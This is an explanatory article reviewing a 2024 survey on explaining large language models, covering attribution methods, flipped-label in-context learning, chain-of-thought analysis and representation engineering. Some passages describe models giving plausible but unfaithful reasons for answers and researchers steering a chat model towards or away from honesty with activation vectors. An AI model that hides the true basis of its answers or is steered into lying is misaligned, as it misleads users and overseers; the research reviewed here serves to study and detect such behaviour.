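# Haiyan Zhao's survey on explaining prompted language models and evaluating explanations

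## What is the survey, and why does it treat prompted models separately?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters that no programmer wrote, and even its developers cannot see why it gave one answer rather than another just by looking inside. Explainability research tries to find these reasons. Zhao, Chen and colleagues review this research in *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2024). They sort the methods, describe how people use the explanations, and discuss how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

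Haiyan Zhao is the survey's first author, followed by Hanjie Chen, Fan Yang, Ninghao Liu, Huiqi Deng, Hengyi Cai, Shuaiqiang Wang, Dawei Yin and Mengnan Du. They posted the first version online in September 2023 and a revision that November, and ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology published the article in February 2024. Zhao was then a doctoral student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, working with Du on model interpretability.

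### Explanations, and how they can mislead

The survey defines explainability as the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms people can understand. It distinguishes local explanations from global ones.

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction. For example, Szczepański and colleagues used a method called LIME to explain the predictions of a model that labels news as real or fake. LIME makes altered copies of a text, typically by deleting words, records how the predicted probability of "fake" changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It then shows the text with a weight on each influential word. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues explain in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) that a higher weight means the word pushed the prediction further towards "fake".

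A global explanation describes what a model, or part of it, has learned in general. OpenAI (2023) produced such explanations for single neurons in GPT-2 XL, one of its older models. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then predicted the neuron's activity on new text from the description alone, and the description scored higher the closer the prediction was to the real activity. GPT-4 described one neuron in the fifth layer as responding to citations, and the neuron's real activations match that description.

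Either kind of explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In an experiment the survey summarises, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models solved multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and the reasons they generated did not mention the pattern. These reasons were plausible, meaning that a reader would find them sensible, but not faithful, meaning that they did not reflect what produced the output. The position of the correct option in the solved examples had helped to produce it. Palikhe and colleagues point out that older kinds of model have the same problem, but expect it to be worse in language models, which are larger and harder to understand.

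### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

The survey divides the field by how a model is adapted to its task. In the fine-tuning paradigm, developers pre-train a model on unlabelled text, then train it on labelled data for one task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example. To build a sentiment classifier, a developer adds a small output layer to BERT and trains the whole model on reviews that people have labelled positive or negative. The resulting model does only this task and returns a label with a probability, so an explanation has a definite aim, to show why the model gave that label.

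In the prompting paradigm, nobody trains the model further for the task. The user describes the task in the prompt or includes a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. The survey divides prompted models by stage of development. A base model, such as Meta's LLaMA-2, has only been pre-trained. It can still learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning, and it can generate intermediate reasoning before an answer, which they call a chain of thought. Meta trained the same network further on instructions and human feedback to produce LLaMA-2-Chat, which is meant to be more helpful and safer. The survey calls such a system an assistant model, though "chat model" is the more common name.

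The split between base and chat models determines which questions the authors ask. For base models, they ask whether explanations placed in the prompt help a model learn a task, how a handful of examples can be enough, and why a chain of thought improves answers. For chat models, they ask whether the knowledge comes from pre-training or from later training, and why these models hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods fluently. The split also affects how the survey is organised. The half on fine-tuning has separate chapters for local and global explanations. In the abstract, the authors announce both kinds for each paradigm, but they organise the half on prompting by base and chat models instead, so readers have to work out which of its studies are local and which are global.

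### Three reasons for setting older methods aside

The survey gives three reasons why methods developed for BERT can't simply be carried over to LLaMA-2. Prompted models rely on reasoning, which makes an explanation of a single example less meaningful. Many methods also need too much computation to be feasible on the largest models. Finally, the models' inner process is too complex for a simple surrogate model, such as the one LIME fits, to capture.

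The claim about single examples has some merit. A classifier goes straight from text to label, so a list of influential words answers much of what a user might ask. When a model generates several paragraphs of reasoning first, the words of the question affect the answer partly through those paragraphs, and a score that links the question directly to the answer leaves out that reasoning.

The survey's later sections on in-context learning and chains of thought seem to conflict with this claim. They draw on two studies that compute saliency scores, which estimate how much each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input influenced the output. These scores explain single examples and come from the same family of methods that researchers had used on BERT. But in both studies the researchers compare scores across conditions, such as prompts with correct and with flipped labels, or prompts with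 and without a chain of thought, to draw conclusions about prompting in general. The survey's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. A user learns rather little from one saliency map about why a reasoning model answered as it did, though researchers may learn something about how prompts work by comparing many maps under controlled changes.

The claim has not held up in its broad form, since researchers evidently still see a point in example-specific explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that assign credit for an output to parts of the input, ranks attribution for large language models as the most active open area in explainable AI. Its list of open problems includes how to credit particular examples in a prompt, a question about single predictions by prompted models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies attribution to cases in which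 language models fail realistic benchmarks.

The argument about computation has held up better. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives each word a Shapley value, which is the word's average contribution to the output over all the combinations of other words that could accompany it. A text of n words has 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for a 20-word sentence and more than 10³⁰ for a 100-word prompt. Approximations avoid running every combination but still need many runs of the model, and each run of a large model takes a lot of computation. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, also call SHAP less practical for large models, but they cite the survey for this and add no new evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* provides stronger support in its assessment of integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input feature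 at a series of steps between a neutral input and the real one. It reports that for a model with a trillion parameters, even this much shorter series of runs requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

The computation required depends on the method, however, and a method designed around the model can avoid much of it. Kariyappa and colleagues found one for models that read strictly from left to right. In such a model, the state at any position depends only on the words up to that point, so an attached classifier can return a provisional prediction after every word in a single run. Each word's score is the change in the prediction when that word is added. Palikhe and colleagues, who describe the technique, list GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 as the models tested, both far below a trillion parameters. They also warn that a provisional prediction on half a text may differ from the one the model would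 give if the other half were masked.

The three reasons leave out lack of access to the model. Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in the first version of *Towards Transparent AI* that methods that need gradients or internal activations are of limited use with closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. For an outside researcher, this can matter more than the amount of computation required.

The surrogate method LIME was already unreliable on BERT. Its word weights need not add up to the model's actual output, and it can give weight to words that are absent. The survey's objection is therefore one of degree, though the difference is large. A weighted list of words is a tolerable approximation of how a classifier behaves on inputs close to one news item, but it is hard to see how it could approximate a page of argument in which each step depends on the steps before it. *Local Additive Feature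 Attribution* raises a more basic difficulty, which is deciding what the prediction is before fitting a surrogate. A classifier returns one number, but a prompted model returns a sequence, so the researcher must choose whether to explain the score of one token, the probability of the whole passage, or whether the answer is correct. The researcher must also choose the features, which could be tokens, sentences, retrieved documents or the whole system prompt. Two researchers who choose differently will get different explanations of the same output, even if neither has made a mistake.

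### What changed between September and November 2023

None of the three reasons is in the September version. The authors had already divided the field into fine-tuning and prompting, but they opened the half on prompting with little more than a list of what it would cover. They added the case against older methods two months later to defend that division. This may be why the case fits the studies that follow it so loosely, since the authors had chosen the saliency studies before they wrote that explanations of single examples mean less for prompted models.

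The November version also has a new part on representation engineering, in which researchers look for directions in a model's internal activations that represent concepts, then shift activations along those directions to change the model's behaviour. The authors expanded their account of hallucination and added two studies of whether chains of thought are faithful, one by Lanham and colleagues and one by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. They also added a call to study models during training to the research challenges, arguing that nearly all existing work examines finished models and can miss abilities that appear abruptly during training.

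### Other ways to sort the same field

Palikhe and colleagues argue that earlier surveys overlook differences in architecture, and they sort methods by architecture instead. An encoder-only model such as BERT processes text in both directions at once and is suited to understanding it. A decoder-only model such as GPT-4 or LLaMA-2 processes text from left to right and generates it one token at a time. An encoder-decoder model such as T5 uses cross-attention to link an encoder, which processes the input, to a decoder, which generates the output. Their overview table lists 24 methods, eight for each architecture.

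This scheme makes it easy to see which tools will run on which model. Kariyappa and colleagues' method, which uses a model's provisional predictions, needs a model that reads from left to right, and a method that traces cross-attention needs a model that has it. The survey by Zhao and colleagues helps much less with this, because it separates fine-tuning from prompting and some model families appear in both halves. The half on fine-tuning includes OpenAI's work on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, although nobody had fine-tuned that model for a task, while the half on prompting includes a study of how GPT-2 learns from examples. Studies of what the pre-trained network contains don't fit naturally in either half, because the two paradigms are ways of using a model.

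Sorting by architecture also hides differences in how models are trained and used. LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat have the same design, so they fall into the same category, which obscures the effect of the chat model's extra training. The decoder-only category also groups classifiers that have an added output layer with models that work from a prompt alone. Palikhe and colleagues recover part of the distinction by marking in their table whether an explanation arises at "prompt time" or afterwards. But they give the prompt-time label both to chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no training, and to WT5, a version of T5 trained on explanations written by people. With the older division, it is easier to tell whether an explanation is a by-product of the prompt or a trained skill.

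Three other papers organise the field without making the distinction between fine-tuning and prompting their main division. Luo and Specia cover only base models and separate local from global analysis. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes explanations of single predictions, analyses of overall behaviour and knowledge, and attempts to identify the computations inside the network. In *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) ask how a model's components hold knowledge, what its internal representations encode, and how the ability to generalise develops in training. They contrast this approach with surveys that summarise techniques, including the 2023 survey.

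Separating prompted models from fine-tuned ones raises a question that other schemes tend to obscure, which is whether the two make predictions for different reasons. On a task such as natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they can perform very differently, especially on data unlike their training data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that their reasons do differ, but concede that nobody had compared explanations of the two comprehensively. In June 2025 Palikhe and colleagues still listed this comparison as an open problem, in much the same words, although their own taxonomy would put a fine-tuned decoder and a prompted one in the same category.

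## How does the survey explain learning from examples and step-by-step reasoning?

A prompt for in-context learning usually contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved case. For sentiment analysis, each example might be a film review labeled "positive" or "negative". A model that then labels a new review correctly may have learned from the examples which reviews go with which label. Or it may rely on the meaning of "positive" it learned in pre-training, and use the examples only to determine the answer's format. Accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same label.

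*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones reduced accuracy only slightly, suggesting that models rely on prior knowledge. But random labels contain no rule to learn, so this result doesn't show what a model does when the examples follow a consistent rule that contradicts the usual meaning of the words. Zhao and colleagues base their account of in-context learning on two studies that tested this.

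### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with swapped labels, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive", but scored the test answers against the correct labels. A model that is 80% accurate with ordinary examples would stay at 80% if it ignored the swapped labels, and would fall to 20% if it followed them perfectly, because every answer would flip. Guessing between the two labels gives 50%, so only a score clearly below 50% shows that the model has overridden the labels' usual meaning.

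The researchers used six two-label tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions, with 16 examples per label in each prompt and 100 test questions per task. They raised the share of flipped labels in the examples in steps from none to all. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels most of the time but not always. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

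In a separate test, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, so a model could learn the mapping only from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM stayed near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but scored well above it with 540 billion. On easier tasks, including classifying film reviews, even small models beat chance.

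Zhao and colleagues conclude that large models can learn to flip their predictions and small ones cannot. The study by Jerry Wei and colleagues supports this less clearly than it appears to. It classes the largest GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion parameters, as "small" because it behaves like the smaller GPT-3 models, which makes the rule partly circular. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002. The evidence is better within the PaLM family, where only size varies.

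The survey also omits the results on instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With all labels flipped, PaLM fell as low as 31%, but no version of Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned counterpart, fell below chance. Flan-PaLM was still better at learning "foo" and "bar", and its 8-billion-parameter version beat the plain one by 9.6%. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made the models better at learning new mappings but also more reliant on familiar ones. This can't be true of every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and readily followed flipped labels. In any case, the survey overstates the ability by calling it "symbolic reasoning unconstrained by semantic priors".

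### Saliency maps of flipped examples

The survey's other source on in-context learning, which it cites under Li's name, examines how much influence the labels have. In *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the SST-2 film reviews to compare saliency scores for prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the labels were correct or flipped. According to the survey, flipping the labels tends to make them less salient in smaller models such as GPT-2 and more salient in large ones such as InstructGPT.

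In the abstract of their April 2024 revision, Liu and colleagues more cautiously describe the effect of flipping as more noticeable in larger models, and do not mention opposite directions. Comparing GPT-2 with InstructGPT also cannot isolate the effect of size, because only InstructGPT had received instruction tuning. Zhao and colleagues call for further analysis across more models, tasks and datasets.

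A less disputed result concerns the reviews themselves. Replacing their emotional words with neutral ones affected saliency less than flipping the labels did.

### Can small models flip after all?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples from SST-2, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override label meanings in models of this size, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can be both "positive" and "negative", so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

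The model's accuracy of 47.4% is close to chance, which means that the flipped examples disrupted its usual reading of the labels without establishing the opposite one, much as in GPT-3. Accuracy also fell further with more examples. On sentiment tasks, it dropped 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and more than 40 with eight. Jerry Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples per prompt, so eight may have been too few for the model to learn the reversed labels.

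Two other results suggest that the limit is not absolute. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all models learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text, including two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers measured improvement at giving the flipped label, which is a lower bar than falling well below chance. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. The researchers treat examples as evidence that gradually shifts the model from one rule to another. Their formula predicted the probability of the flipped label as they varied the number of examples and as they pushed the model's internal activations towards the flipped rule.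 Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.96 on data they had not used to fit it.

How far a model departs from a label's usual meaning seems to depend on its size, its training and the number of examples. The findings fit this gradual account better than the survey's division between models that can follow flipped labels and models that cannot.

### What happens inside the network

None of these experiments explains how a network with fixed weights can learn a rule from a prompt. The survey's best answer is a passage on induction heads, in its half on fine-tuned models. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. An induction head combines two attention heads in different layers. One copies information about each token to the next position, and the other uses this information to predict what comes next. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a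 text and "Ada" appears again later, the pair can predict "Lovelace".

Researchers found that induction heads form at the same stage of training as in-context learning, and that disabling them changes in-context learning. Zhao and colleagues caution that this evidence may not apply to large models, which have many more layers and other components. Completing a repeated phrase, as induction heads do, is also simpler than labelling a new review.

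*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) studies prompts made of short statements of the form "query is answer". The researchers computed saliency scores between positions in the middle layers. The strongest links ran from the answers in the examples to the final "is", where the model must produce its own answer. In a task that required factual knowledge, later examples had higher scores. In a categorisation task, all examples mattered about equally, perhaps because the model needs several of them to establish the categories. The labels therefore have a definite role in the computation, as the flipped-label results suggested, although saliency scores do not identify what information passes along a link.

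### Saliency scores and chains of thought

The survey also turns to saliency to explain why a chain of thought improves answers. The basic score is a derivative:

s_j = ∂f(x)/∂x_j

Here f(x) is the model's output and x_j is the j-th input token. The score is large if a small change to the token would change the output a lot. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the derivative is also a list, and researchers have to reduce it to one number. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this in two ways in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. The L1 norm adds the absolute values of the derivatives. "Gradient × input" multiplies each derivative by the corresponding number in the token's list and adds the products. For a token represented as (2, −1) with derivatives (0.5, 0.3), the L1 norm is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and gradient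 × input is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.7. The researchers used the model's score for the first token of its final answer as f. They also computed contrastive versions, in which f is the difference between the scores of two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no".

The researchers mainly used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and took 50 questions from each of four datasets covering film reviews, coin flips, common sense and school mathematics. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, either with reasoning or with the answer alone. They marked by hand the words in each question that a person would need to answer it, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem.

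Wu and colleagues expected a chain of thought to raise the scores of these words, but the scores fell on all four datasets and with every scoring method. They suggest that the longer prompt and the generated reasoning spread the influence over more tokens. The scores also leave out any influence the question has through the generated reasoning, because the method treats that reasoning as fixed input.

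The scores did become more stable, changing less when the researchers reworded a question and less across 20 runs in which the model generated different text. The pattern did not quite hold for GPT-Neo, a smaller model, on reworded coin-flip questions.

Zhao and colleagues report that the scores became more stable but not that they fell. They repeat Wu and colleagues' suggestion that steadier attention to the question may produce more consistently accurate answers, but Wu and colleagues' study gives little reason to believe this. With a chain of thought, GPT-J's scores were steadier on the mathematics problems, yet it went from only one correct answer in 50 to two, and from one to three on the reworded versions. On the reworded coin flips, it dropped from 37 to 35. Accuracy clearly rose only on film reviews, from 25 to 32.

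Dilution might explain the stability. Wu and colleagues compare raw scores, and if every score shrinks to a tenth of its size, so do the differences between scores. A better test would use a model large enough to benefit from a chain of thought (about 100 billion parameters in earlier work) and check whether its scores are steadier on the questions it answers correctly.

### Changing the reasoning in the examples

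A more direct approach is to alter the reasoning in the worked examples and see whether accuracy drops. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) did this mainly with PaLM-62B in *Text and Patterns*, and Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) did it with text-davinci-002 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Both teams tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Reasoning in the worked examples | Correct answers |
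|---|---|---|
| PaLM-62B | None, answers only | 10.1% |
| PaLM-62B | Correct | 27.4% |
| PaLM-62B | Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7% |
| PaLM-62B | Wrong equations | 24.4% |
| PaLM-62B | Words without equations | 21.5% |
| PaLM-62B | Equations without words | 10.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | None, answers only | 15.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | Correct | 48.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | On topic but logically invalid | 39.5% |
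| text-davinci-002 | Steps out of order | 23.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | About a different problem | 11.0% |

Correct reasoning in the examples matters surprisingly little. PaLM-62B kept about 83% of its improvement when the equations were wrong, and text-davinci-002 kept about 73% when the logic was invalid. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh describe the steps as a "beacon" that shows the model which symbols to replicate in its answer, and infer from their results that the steps may not mainly teach it how to solve the task. The survey adopts this reading with less hedging. It also cites Wang and colleagues here but does not report what they found.

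Wang and colleagues' findings fit only part of the beacon idea. One of their examples asks how many chocolates remain if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The version with invalid reasoning subtracts 32 from 42, introduces an unexplained 6 and still arrives at 39. After reading examples like this, text-davinci-002 generated sound reasoning in almost all the cases where it reached the right answer, so it had not copied the logic it was shown. It also could not have solved such problems by copying symbols from the question, since neither the intermediate total of 74 nor the answer of 39 appears there. Wang and colleagues argue that the model had already learned to reason in pre-training, and that the examples showed it what form the output should take. When the examples were about a different problem, the model drifted off topic in 15 of the 20 outputs they inspected.

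Correctness matters more on some tasks than on others. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also asked PaLM-62B whether sentences about athletes were plausible. Accuracy was 71.1% without reasoning and 93.7% with it, but fell to 46.0% when the examples linked players to the wrong sports. Wang and colleagues add that many of the altered prompts in that study were still valid, because the questions had changed to match the reasoning. A prompt with different numbers in both the question and the reasoning is a correct example of a different problem, so it should be expected to work.

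### Models trained to reason

Developers now train many models to generate long chains of thought without examples in the prompt, and worked examples can make these models less accurate. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one example reduced accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three reduced it by up to 35%. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the old one and copied steps from the examples almost word for word.

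The kind of copying that the beacon reading describes does occur, but here it leads to wrong answers. The researchers got better results when a model first extracted a general strategy from the example and then solved the problem without seeing the example. The score of GPT-4.1, which is not a specialised reasoning model, rose from 34% without examples to 48% with this procedure. Contrary to the survey's reading, worked examples can evidently convey something about how to solve a problem, at least when the procedure separates the method from the details.

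With no examples to alter, researchers have turned to the reasoning that the model generates itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much each sentence affects the final answer. They let the model continue 100 times from a point just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that it can write something else. They keep the alternatives that differ in meaning and compare the two sets of final answers:

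importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. By this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt and revisited earlier work. Calculations mattered less, but they ranked highest when the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. These results are compatible because a calculation may supply the number the answer needs, but once the model has a plan, it will usually carry out that calculation anyway.

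The evidence comes mainly from one model with 14 billion parameters and 20 chains of thought on ten problems. The method also takes a lot of computation, since covering every sentence in an average chain of 144 sentences would require about 14,000 continuations.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It deletes one sentence or other unit at a time, from the question or from the reasoning, and runs the remaining text through the model without generating anything new. It records how the deletion changes the log probability of each later step, then fits a linear model:

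log probability of step t ≈ γ_t + Σ α_s,t I(x_s) + Σ β_r,t I(y_r)

I(x_s) is 1 if part s of the question is present and 0 if it is missing, and I(y_r) is defined the same way for an earlier step r. The weights α and β are the importance scores, and γ_t is a constant. Each run measures the effect on all later steps, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of units. A chain of 144 sentences needs about 150 runs.

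The researchers tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets. They compared it with a faster technique from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks the model's attention to one sentence at a time, and judged each method by how much the model's behaviour changed when they disturbed the steps that method ranked highest. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did better by up to 15–30%, depending on the model. Because its scores apply to one fixed chain of thought, AttriCoT can't detect when the model would have reached the same answer by another route after losing a step. The resampling used by Bogdan and colleagues can detect this.

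## What does it say about internal representations and chat models?

Representation engineering works on the numbers inside the network, whereas the methods in the previous section trace an answer to words in the prompt or in the model's reasoning. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called its activation. This list has 4,096 entries in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. If a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, researchers can measure how far an activation lies along that direction and push it further. *Representation Engineering* (2023) by Zou, Phan and colleagues, the survey's main source on this method, calls the measurement "reading" and the push "control".

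### Finding a direction and pushing along it

Zou and colleagues began with prompts that evoke the concept. For honesty, they put each true statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and then after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations at each token of the statement. The statement is the same in both versions, so subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of what they encode about its subject and leaves the effect of the instruction.

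The researchers then reversed the sign of every second difference and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. Without the reversal, the analysis would remove the shift that all the pairs share, because it subtracts the average. The result is a "reading vector", v. Typically, 5 to 128 stimuli are enough to find one.

To read a new activation R, they multiply each of its entries by the corresponding entry of v and add the products. A high score indicates honesty. To control the model, they change the activation while the model is generating text:

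R′ = R ± αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. Suppose an activation had only two entries, R = (1, −1), and that v = (0.6, 0.8). The score is 1 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = −0.2, which is slightly on the dishonest side. Adding v with α = 1 gives (1.6, −0.2), which scores 0.8. Subtracting it gives (0.4, −1.8), which scores −1.2.

In the paper's example, the user asks for a fact about the world, and the model correctly names Mount Everest as the highest mountain. Subtracting the honesty vector makes the model place the highest mountain in the United States. When the model is prompted to lie, adding the vector restores the correct answer.

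The survey describes this result as showing great potential, but the benchmark figures are more modest. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues measured how often two chat models gave the highest probability to the true option:

| Method of control | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
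| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained adapter (LoRRA) | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The reading vector, the method the survey describes, helped much less than the contrast vector or the adapter. It shifts the model's activations in the same direction for every input. A contrast vector is computed for each input from the difference between the activations under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, which takes over three times as much computation. The adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to produce a similar shift without the additional runs of the model.

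### What reading shows and what changing shows

The honesty vector distinguished "honest" from "dishonest" prompts with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples, which shows that the activations contain information about the instruction. The model may not use this information, however, and Zou and colleagues classify such results as correlation.

It is also uncertain whether the vector measures only honesty. A lie detector built from it also responded when the model was discussing lying, in phrases such as "say that I did better". A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Both detectors seem to respond to the topic of the text as well as to the model's conduct.

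Changing the activations gives causal evidence, because nothing else that could affect the output is changed. A direction can be accurate for reading a concept from the activations but have little effect on the output. In an experiment on how pleasant a described situation is, the direction found by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, was the most accurate for reading, but pushing the activations along it had almost no effect. The researchers also removed each direction to see whether the model became worse at the task. Removing one direction that had done well at both reading and control did not make the model worse, so the model could evidently do without it.

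Zhao and colleagues end their account of representation engineering by cautioning that further ablation studies are needed to identify its strengths and weaknesses. An ablation study removes one part of a system to see what depends on it. The removal test is a small ablation study, and the survey could have reported it.

The survey also classifies this work under base models, but only part of it fits there. Zou and colleagues deliberately used chat models to study behaviours such as honesty, since these depend on following instructions. They tested the lie detector on Vicuna-33B, another chat model. In a direct comparison, information about truthfulness remained easy to read through almost all the middle and late layers of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, but often became harder to read in the later layers of the base version. The chat model's further training had apparently changed the representation itself,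 and the survey's division between base and chat models ought to show this difference.

### Truth, place and time

The survey supports its account with two further studies. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to separate true statements from false ones. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, so they must have learned something that was not only about numbers.

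They then shifted the activations along each probe's direction and checked whether this changed the model's verdict on a translation. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, logistic regression on the city statements gave a direction that scored only 0.13 for turning false to true and 0.19 for turning true to false. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gave a direction that scored 0.77 and 0.90. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying the translations, so accuracy was again a poor guide to how well a probe's direction controls the model's verdicts.

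A successful push doesn't prove that the direction is labelled correctly, either. Marks and Tegmark fitted another direction to text that made no factual claims but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. This direction separated true from false statements poorly on some datasets, yet pushing along it in the same model scored 0.70 and 0.54. They suggest this is because true translations also tend to be probable text. They also acknowledge that their simple statements cannot distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed. The survey reports that the probes generalise well and that the directions can induce true or false output, but leaves out these qualifications.

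In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark passed the names of nearly 40,000 places through base LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used in the fitting. For places within New York City, the figure was only 36%. A similar formula for the year historical figures died reached 84%.

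These results could arise without any internal map. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates and place every city at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries when fitting the probe. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents space itself, and warn that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. The interventions by Marks and Tegmark go further towards an explanation than these probing results, which describe what the activations contain, because the interventions change what the model does.

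### Zhao's later work

In their 2024 review of internal mechanisms, Zhao and colleagues treat representation engineering as a way to find out what knowledge activations encode, and no longer put it under base models. They also add studies of other directions. One group found "function vectors" in attention heads that make a model carry out a task without any examples in the prompt. Another reduced toxic output by subtracting directions associated with toxicity. They also note that place and time are easiest to read about halfway through a network, and that nobody has explained why.

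Zhao then turned to a practical weakness, which is that the direction found for a concept depends on the examples used to find it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, a paper for the ICLR conference in 2025, replace the single vector with a distribution. For a concept such as "bird", GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions that fit and 5,000 that did not. The researchers drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a classifier on the model's activations and kept its direction. They repeated this 1,000 times and fitted a normal distribution to the results:

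w ~ N(μ, Σ)

μ is the average of the 1,000 vectors, and Σ measures how much each entry varies around it. The researchers treat the entries as independent to simplify the calculation, then draw new vectors from within one standard deviation of the average.

They judge these vectors partly by "faithfulness", which here means that the new vectors resemble the original 1,000 and classify examples about as well, a less demanding standard than the usual one. Vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to the originals will resemble them almost by construction, and neither check shows that the model relies on the concept. Steering is a better test, and the researchers report that using the vectors to make film reviews more joyful gave a better balance between effect and fluency than using single vectors. All 1,000 vectors came from the same pool of descriptions, so the distribution may understate how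 much the direction would change if someone else wrote the examples.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to clean the activations before computing a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them inactive, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The researchers score each feature by how well it separates examples of the concept from other examples:

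s = |mean with concept − mean without| / (variance with + variance without)

The researchers multiply the highest-scoring features by a factor of 10 to 100, rebuild the activations, and compute the direction from the rebuilt activations. This gives more weight to the features that matter most for the concept and less to the rest, which they regard mainly as noise.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this improved two standard methods on all six concepts tested, by 2 to 16 percentage points. With 50 prompts per concept, a 2-point improvement is one extra output. The method also adds two settings, tried in up to 35 combinations, and some of the improvement may come from this wider search.

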